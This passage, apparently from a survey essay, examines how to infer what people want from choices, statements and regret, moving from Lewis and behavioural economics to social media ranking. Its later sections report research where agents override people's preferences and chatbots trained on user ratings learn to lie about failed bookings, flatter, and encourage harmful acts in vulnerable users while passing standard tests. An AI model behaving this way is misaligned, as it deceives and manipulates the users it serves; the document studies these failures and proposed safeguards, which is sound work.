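Lewis expected some questions of interpretation to have no single answer. He accepted that even if we know when each of Karl's sentences is true, we may be able to divide them into meaningful parts in more than one way. He also found it hard to deny that the constraints could conflict, so that no interpretation satisfies them all and several compromises are equally good. One of his examples was the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

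The impulsive diner is a similar case. Rationalization supports the reading that he wants cake, because that makes sense of his choice at every dinner. If he says he would rather eat fruit, Truthfulness supports fruit, and Charity may too if the interpreter cares about health. The interpreter has to weigh these principles against each other, and Lewis did not specify the weights.

But he refused to accept that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, they would have proved that some constraints were still missing. He called this a credo and gave no argument that the missing constraints must exist. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not contradict his view, because it concerns an observer who sees behaviour but has none of the constraints.

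Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that if several equally good schemes of interpretation conflict, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. We can either credit Karl with only what the schemes agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns to him. On the cautious option, the diner wants a pleasant dinner, and there may be no fact about which dish he wants. On the daring option, he wants cake more than fruit and also fruit more than cake.

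In the postscript, Lewis also stopped treating Karl in isolation and compared him to a pocket calculator with a manufacturing defect. In working calculators of the same model, a certain hardware state means that a register holds a particular number. That state means the same thing in the defective calculator, even though it doesn't have its usual effects. Similarly, Karl may want something because he is in the state that counts as wanting it in people generally, even though it doesn't lead to the usual behaviour in him. If most people in the diner's inner state pick the fruit, that supports saying that he wants fruit and something is keeping him from choosing it.

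This lets the realist use other people's brains and behaviour as evidence of what the diner wants. It allows for an occasional anti-rational person, though not for a whole population of them. But the observer has to decide which group to compare the diner with. The same state might usually lead people in general to choose fruit and people who crave sugar to choose cake. Lewis accepted that the choice of group could be a further source of indeterminacy.

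Lewis later faced an argument by Hilary Putnam that any theory can be made true if we are free to reinterpret its words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, and that the right interpretation picks the natural ones. For example, "green" refers to being green, not to being green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards. With a list of natural properties, we could also identify which programming languages are reasonable, which Armstrong and Mindermann had to leave to intuition. But we could not use the list to choose between the interpretations of the diner, because cake and fruit are equally natural things to want.

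In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) defends Lewis's theory and argues that common objections rest on myths about how it works. Daniel Dennett was less optimistic than Lewis about finding a single correct interpretation of a person. He held that having beliefs and desires amounts to behaving in a way that others can usefully predict by treating you as a rational agent. When two interpretations predict equally well, he thought no deeper fact makes one of them correct, although the pattern in the behaviour is real. On Dennett's view, the diner's friends could know everything about him without there being a fact about whether he wants the cake.

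### The economists' version

Economists traditionally measured what is good for people by what they choose, on the assumption that people choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, pointed out that we cannot infer what is good for people from their choices alone, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Their extreme example is a person whose happiness depends on what was available as well as on what she gets. She is happiest if a painful death is her only option, less happy if she can choose between death and cake and takes the cake, and least happy if she can choose and takes death. She will always take the cake. Asking whether she would like to have the choice doesn't help, because she wants to have no way of avoiding death.

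Nobody thinks this person exists, but milder cases are realistic. A diner might be happier in a canteen without cake and still never ask the staff to remove it, because asking would mean admitting that he can't resist it. He would make the same choices as someone who isn't tempted by cake at all.

Kőszegi and Rabin propose starting from an assumption that hardly anyone would dispute, using it to expose a mistake, and then using the mistake to discover less obvious preferences, rather than concluding that preferences are a matter of definition. Suppose someone has seen a fair coin land heads three times. They turn down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and take one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The first bet is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50. If they care only about average winnings, they must think that the chance of tails is above about 54 per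 cent. Suppose they also make the opposite error after three tails, and neither error when there are no earlier flips. The likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due".

The same person, again after three heads, chooses between two fruit bets. One gives four apples for heads or four oranges for tails. The other gives five oranges for heads or five apples for tails. They take the first, giving up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on tails, which they think is due. So they probably like oranges more than apples. An observer who assumed they had correct beliefs about the coin would miss this preference.

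One could say instead that the person enjoys betting on a change. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin call such a preference "wacky" and argue that the fallacy is the better theory because it is simpler and carries over to new situations. They also take utility to describe real experiences, which makes them realists. But their argument has to assume that people like money. An anti-rational person who hates money and oranges would place the same bets, and the theory that the person is anti-rational carries over just as well. The example works because almost everyone accepts the assumption about money, while the diner's case has no starting assumption that is equally safe.

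B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to assume less. Their proposal, as described in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), separates what a person chooses from the conditions in which they choose, such as how a canteen displays its food. If someone picks one thing over another in all conditions, the analyst counts it as better for them. If the choice changes with the conditions, the analyst accepts that the ranking is ambiguous. To reduce the ambiguity, the analyst may delete "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's attention, handling of information or ability to carry out a decision.

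Suppose the diner takes cake over yoghurt whether or not the cake is covered, but takes cake over fruit only when he can see the cake. Under the rule, cake ranks above yoghurt, and cake and fruit are unranked. An analyst who thinks that the sight of cake weakens the diner's self-control will delete the choices he made when he could see it, which ranks fruit above cake. An analyst who thinks that he doesn't pay proper attention to a covered dish will delete the choices he made when the cake was covered, which ranks cake above fruit. The rule is useful because it shows exactly where the analyst needs a normative assumption, but the analyst still has to choose which one to make.

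### A mug with two prices

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a right choice to recover. They discuss an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug as a gift and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. The median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers.

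When offered $5, a typical student in the first group takes the money and a typical student in the second keeps the mug, although both could leave with either. Being told "this is yours" a minute earlier seems a poor reason to more than double a mug's value, so something has gone wrong if a person's answer depends on it, but it is unclear which answer is wrong. The owners may exaggerate how much they would mind losing the mug, in which case it is worth $3.12, or the choosers may be unable to imagine how much they would enjoy owning it, in which case it is worth $7.12. Splitting the difference gives $5.12, but no student's choice supports that figure in particular. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the mug and any sum between the two prices unranked until an analyst declares one group's choices suspect.

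Some mistakes are much clearer. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made an error, because it gets nothing for the extra money. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such ranking for mugs and cakes.

Other cases fall in between. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever the time of delivery. Kőszegi and Rabin would investigate this by offering people a small payment for correctly predicting what they will choose later. If hungry people keep predicting a big meal and then choose a small one, hunger has distorted their beliefs about their future appetite. That finding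 would still leave open whether a worker who is peckish next week is better off with an apple or a Mars bar.

### The rational agent inside

Many economists assume that a single consistent preference lies beneath such choices. In their work on nudges, Cass Sunstein and Thaler aim to make people better off by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to work out what someone would have chosen under those conditions. They argue that this involves picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Researchers have measured the shell's biases, but nobody has explained how the inner agent thinks or why its preferences should be consistent.

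To test the idea, they imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit according to which the canteen displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is a version of Joe without his failings. He knows everything that eating fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he could resist either. But if these facts don't settle which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front. He makes no error of reasoning by acting on that feeling, so removing all of Joe's failings may not remove the effect of the display. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and we would learn very little about Joe from it.

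Armstrong's framework uses a planner and a reward function only to describe a policy, so it doesn't need an inner agent to exist, even though the pair can look like a shell with an agent inside. Someone who takes one reward function to be what the person wanted all along does assume such an agent.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice that they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She can act on a consistent set of preferences fitted to those answers, just as an economist studying unemployment has to assign one address to a person with two homes. Neither should claim to have uncovered a hidden truth. This position is close to Armstrong's view that the assumptions are part of a definition.

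The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they had criticised, commented on their paper, and they replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argued that purification needs no inner agent if rationality is a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than a procedure inside them. This answers the charge of bad psychology. The mug is still a problem, because a standard of fit can show that $3.12 and $7.12 are inconsistent without showing which price to discard.

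### What each side should expect

If the diner has a preference that exists independently of how anyone measures it, different methods should increasingly agree as they improve. Suppose his regret, his response times and his considered answers each point to the right dish 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three point to fruit, the odds that he prefers it rise from even to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. But if all three methods depend on the same people's idea of what counts as a mistake, they may share their errors, and their agreement could be little stronger evidence than a single result.

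Someone who thinks the assumptions define the preference should expect agreement only where people's standards agree. Armstrong believes people interpret one another in similar ways, so he can expect much agreement, and convergence alone would not prove him wrong. He should also expect some gaps to remain however much data anyone collects. Testing ten thousand more students would measure more precisely how they value the mug when choosing and when selling, but there is no reason to think it would close the gap between the two values. Lewis's position suggests agreement about most of what people want and lasting ties in cases like the compulsive thief's.

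Lasting disagreement between methods would not refute realists either, because they can always say that one of the methods is faulty. To make the prediction testable, realists would have to say in advance which methods they trust and in which cases. They could first apply the methods to choices that nearly everyone counts as mistakes, such as picking the more expensive tariff, and then apply them unchanged to the mug and cake cases. If methods with different assumptions agreed on one price for the mug, it would be much harder to argue that there was no true preference to find.

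A realist would treat the diner's "no" as one more piece of evidence, and might reasonably conclude that the diner is wrong about himself. Someone who shares Armstrong's view would have to ask whether the diner rejects the conclusion or the rule behind it, because a rule he would never accept is a poor definition of what he wants.

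## When the signals disagree or a system optimises for one of them

The diner eats cake every night, says he would rather eat fruit, and regrets the cake half an hour later. A helper has to decide which of these signals to follow. If the helper is a machine that acts on its conclusions, it may also change what the diner does, says and regrets. Social media is useful for studying both problems because platforms record what people do in great detail, and researchers have asked some of the same people what they want.

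### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The paper shows that even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can harm them if it assumes that they want whatever they keep consuming.

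In their model, two systems share control of each user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the item appeals to system 1 and the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, each item gives it an average benefit of v, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have done instead.

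A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which cost W each and bring system 2 nothing:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees this and doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows what happens if W = 1 and v = 1.5.

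| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts only items would see the same rise from 10 to 14 whether its content had become more interesting or more moreish, although the first change helps users and the second harms them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises use leaves users with no benefit. Beyond that level users stop visiting, so the platform sees use grow steadily and then collapse as moreishness increases.

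Moreishness can also come with real enjoyment. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The benefit climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0 at about p = 0.9, where use is highest. To stop raising p at the right point, the platform would have to know the benefit, which it can't observe.

Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and the model would describe behaviour equally well without it. Someone who thought people's reflective selves were joyless and anxious could count the four extra crisps as the best part of the party.

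### Time people planned not to spend

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) used a randomised experiment to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a combined 153 minutes a day at the start.

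A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones strict enough to matter and still had them in the final weeks. On average, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Another random group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use during one three-week period. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

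Allcott and colleagues then modelled temptation by assuming that, when the time comes, people act as if an hour of use were worth γ more than they valued it in advance. The payments of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, which shows how strongly people respond to a change in the value of an hour. The limits initially cut use by 24 minutes, so the researchers put γ at about $1.10 an hour. Giving in today also strengthens tomorrow's habit, so their model predicts that removing temptation permanently would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. In a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe this as about one-third of social media use.

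The limits reduced use by 16 per cent on average, and the rest of the estimated 31 per cent comes from the model of habit. That model predicts that the limits should have had more effect as old habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use them. However, the researchers cautiously assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and most of their alternative assumptions gave higher estimates. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers who were not representative of American adults.

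The normative assumption is that the earlier self is right. If the limits had applied strictly to participants' original use, they would have cut it by 53 minutes a day. But most participants could postpone a limit, some immediately and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and these postponements account for most of the gap between 53 minutes and the actual cut of 22. An observer who sides with the earlier self will count each postponement as a lapse. An observer who sides with the later self might instead say that someone postponed a limit on Tuesday because a friend had just posted important news, which they couldn't have known about when they set the limit on Sunday.

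Several other signals favoured the Sunday self. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, and those with limits reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. The benefits were greater for people who had initially said they wanted to cut down. But most of these signals are reflective judgements too, so they are not independent evidence that reflective preferences should take priority. An overall measure of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the payments and by 0.04 with the limits, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Allcott and colleagues didn't attempt a full welfare analysis because they couldn't tell whether people who used social media less for years would enjoy the peace or miss their friends.

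### Ranking by use or by stated preference

Platforms can ask people which posts they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how using the answers would change what people see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

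Earlier tests at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm selects their tweets than when tweets appear in chronological order. But participants valued the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations more overall, and valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and reading them made participants feel worse about those opponents.

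Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement timeline. However, nearly all the drop in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets by their opponents, and the drop in hostility came from showing them fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. The new timeline also didn't significantly improve how people felt about their opponents compared with the engagement timeline.

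So stated preferences may filter out some of what people do on impulse, but people can also calmly prefer to hear only from their own side. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. An observer therefore can't assume that the preference that looks more tolerant is the reflective one.

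The result might also change if people had more to choose from. The third timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, and the algorithm had picked roughly half of them for engagement, so polite posts from opponents may have been rare. The 2026 study *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* supports a more hopeful view. It found that young adults' own selections differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random selections did, and suggests that stated preferences could expose people to a broader range of views.

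Milli and colleagues also tried favouring less hostile tweets when a person had rated several tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more of their own side. But the improvement came from a judgement about what is good for society, not about what the person wants.

The way a platform asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview, and 29 per cent preferred the ordinary one. Among people who specified their feed manually in a structured format, 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent the ordinary one. A company that tried only the manual method might wrongly conclude that asking people was hardly worthwhile.

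### One button as an anchor

A platform usually has far more records of clicks than answers to questions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, therefore looked for an "anchor", one action whose meaning they could assume, and used it to interpret all the others. They studied Twitter notifications and treated "value" as a hidden property that each notification either had or lacked for its recipient. Their anchor was clicking "See less often", because they assumed that nobody who clicks it values the notification.

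An invented example shows how the anchor helps determine whether a click is a sign of value. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value, whether or not they clicked on them, and on none of the ones they do value. If they press it on 1.4 per cent of all the notifications they clicked on, then 1.4/2 = 70 per cent of those had no value, and a click is a bad sign. But people often have to click to find out what a tweet is about before they can reject it, so they may press the button more often on worthless notifications they have clicked on. If they press it on 4 per cent of these, only 1.4/4 = 35 per cent of the clicked notifications had no value, and a click is a good sign.

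Milli and colleagues faced this choice with data from millions of users. Their first realistic model left out the effect of opening a notification on the chance of pressing the button, and their final model included it. The table shows the inferred probability that a person valued a notification, given that they took each action. The models start from a probability of 0.5.

| Action | Ignoring the effect of opening | Including it |
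|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Staying for more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

They preferred the final model partly because they expected all of these actions to be signs of value. Their explanation for the change is sensible, but they also used their own judgement of what a reasonable result is, like Armstrong's programmer who adjusts a clickbait detector until it looks right.

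The researchers needed a further assumption to estimate how often people click on things they don't value. They treated notifications that Twitter had sent at random as having no value and half of those chosen by its algorithm as valuable. They warn that if Twitter had trained the algorithm to attract clicks, people might click on its choices more often for reasons other than valuing them. The measure designed to replace engagement would then still partly reward it.

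An anchor also works badly when impulse stops people from using it. The final model treats staying for more than 12 seconds as slightly better evidence of value than replying. But someone who can't look away from an argument may never press "See less often", even if they later wish they had done something else. Milli and colleagues considered using the "Favorite" button as a positive anchor, but noted that people also use it to save a tweet or end a conversation. They recommend checking estimates of value against surveys, and against whether people complain or leave once a platform starts using the estimates.

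### When an unlikely preference is easier to satisfy

Once a system acts on its conclusions, it can change the behaviour it learned from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the products, and infers that they really like those products. In their more extreme case, an agent can either leave a person alone or choose a new reward function, R′, and make the person pursue it perfectly.

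Suppose the diner wants fruit, and the agent can make him spend his evenings folding napkins. Two accounts fit everything he would do. In the likely one, he always wants fruit and folds napkins only because the agent forces him to. In the unlikely one, he wants fruit if the agent leaves him alone, but wants to fold napkins if it intervenes. The agent can't rule out the unlikely account by watching him, so suppose it gives that account a probability of 5 per cent.

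If the agent leaves the diner alone, he gains 10 under either account. If it intervenes, he folds an enormous number of napkins, which is worth 100 if the unlikely account is true. He still eats nearly as well as before, so he gains 8 if the likely account is true. The expected values are

leaving him alone = 10

overriding him = 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 5 + 7.6 = 12.6.

An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore override him, even though it assigns a 95 per cent probability to this making him worse off. With these numbers, it would override him whenever the unlikely account had a probability above about 2.2 per cent.

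More generally, let ε be the probability of the unlikely account and π′ the policy that is best for R′. If the person would choose perfectly when left alone, the agent gains by overriding them whenever

ε·V\*(R′) + (1 − ε)·V(π′, R) > V\*(R).

The agent also chooses R′, so it can search for a reward function that is easy to satisfy and barely interferes with what the person probably wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a small probability.

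The agent has an even simpler reason to override a person who makes mistakes. Suppose the diner could gain 10 by eating fruit every night, but gives in to cake so often that he gains only 7. The agent can raise his gain to 10 by taking control and making him eat fruit. It would do this even if it were certain what he wanted, so it doesn't need an unlikely account.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's formal definition, an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, or missed reward. The napkin example fits this definition reasonably well. If the diner really wants fruit, folding napkins causes him a regret of 2, whereas leaving him alone causes none.

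The definition gives the wrong answer for the fallible diner. Leaving him alone has a regret of 3, because he gains 7 when he could have gained 10, while controlling every meal has a regret of 0. The definition can therefore count failing to make him perfectly rational as overriding him, but not controlling everything he eats. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this flaw and explain that the definition has no natural zero or default and doesn't represent self-determination. It also requires the observer to have already chosen the right reward function. Under the unlikely account, the agent would cause a regret of 90 by leaving the diner alone and none by making him fold napkins.

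Real systems may face a milder form of this incentive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes 2022 research on how recommender systems can gain by shifting people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Armstrong and Mindermann's agent calculates the value of overriding someone, but a chatbot can learn by trial and error to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. At the start, the chatbots had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well.

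Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to do whatever earned good ratings. In therapy conversations, they encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking failed, they told the user it had succeeded. They left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and they agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues had first assumed that every user would reward this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. They then made only 2 per cent of users vulnerable, giving them traits that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

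The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing in examples of safe behaviour. These had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, although its scores on the standard tests improved. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not always. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

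These experiments show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but not how common those weaknesses are. The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They also acknowledge that their setup for advice about harmful actions was unrealistic. They repeated the main finding with a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, but did not test it with real users.

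*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave to conversations that might weaken their control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. The ratings therefore show a risk in training on such feedback, but they don't show that Claude had learned to exploit it.

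*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, says that if raters reward affirmation, a model may learn to agree with a frightened person's interpretation of events when it should only comfort them. The paper cites the fact that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering as a sign that such problems are not rare.

However, a chatbot may not have learned flattery from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced flattery through every saved stage of training in fully open models, and concludes that it arises mainly when models learn to predict text and imitate selected answers, before developers train them on human preferences. This weakens the general case for blaming flattery on users' ratings. It doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots became much worse during training on feedback, but it means developers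 should compare a model before and after that stage.

### Assumptions that would resist manipulation

Judging an answer after its consequences would catch the false booking, because the traveller would eventually find out. It might not catch the chatbot that talked someone out of the trip, since that person may never learn that the booking failed. A user who has adopted the chatbot's view of a harmful habit might still approve of its advice months later. A signal protects people only if the system can't change it along with the behaviour it is meant to check.

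We can use the napkin example to test other premises. The table shows the value of overriding a diner who would gain 10 if left alone, and the fallible diner, who would gain 7.

| Added premise | Forcing napkins on the first diner | Forcing fruit on the fallible diner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6: overrides | 10: overrides |
| No reward function can be worth more than 40 | 9.6: leaves alone | 10: overrides |
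| Wants that the agent creates don't count | 8: leaves alone | 10: overrides |
| Taking control without consent costs 4 | 8.6: leaves alone | 6: leaves alone |
| Created wants don't count, and taking control costs 4 | 4: leaves alone | 6: leaves alone |

Penalising control seems to be enough in both cases, but it fails if the agent can find a more rewarding hobby. If folding napkins were worth 200, overriding the first diner would be worth 0.05 × 200 + 7.6 − 4 = 13.6. If created wants don't count, the size of that reward doesn't matter. The last combination is therefore the safest of the five, because one premise removes the incentive to create easy wants and the other protects people who make mistakes.

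Neither premise comes from observing the diner, and both have drawbacks. People acquire many good tastes from others. If a friend persuades the diner to try melon and he comes to love it, a rule against created wants would give that love no weight. The penalty for taking control also needs a specific value. With a penalty of 4, the agent would let the diner lose 3 through his own mistakes but would step in if he were losing 5. Someone who thinks people should be free to make larger mistakes would set a higher penalty.

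The combination also needs a baseline for judging whether the agent has created a want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which compares how a person's preferences would develop under a system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. Designers would then limit the size and speed of the difference. For example, if the diner would come to choose cake on 60 per cent of evenings under the baseline policy and on 90 per cent under a canteen's recommendations, the recommendations would have raised that share by 30 percentage points.

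This supplies the default that Armstrong and Mindermann's definition lacks, but someone has to choose the baseline, and the right choice may depend on a person's culture and stage of life. On Twitter, even a chronological timeline isn't fully neutral. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the engagement algorithm has shown them, so over the years the algorithm shapes that timeline too. Keeping people's preferences exactly as they were isn't a good default either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that a system tied closely to someone's past preferences will fit them less well as they and their society change.

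Consent can be manipulated too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording a question sometimes changed people's answers, so a system that chooses how to ask for permission may be able to get it from people who would otherwise refuse. It is safer for people to decide before the system can influence them, as Allcott and colleagues' participants did when they set limits for the following day.

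A canteen could do something similar by letting the diner take cake off his menu the day before and put it back after a short wait. This would give him some protection against impulse while still letting him change his plan. The longer the wait, the less say he would have when hungry, and the canteen could not infer from what he eats or regrets how long the wait should be.
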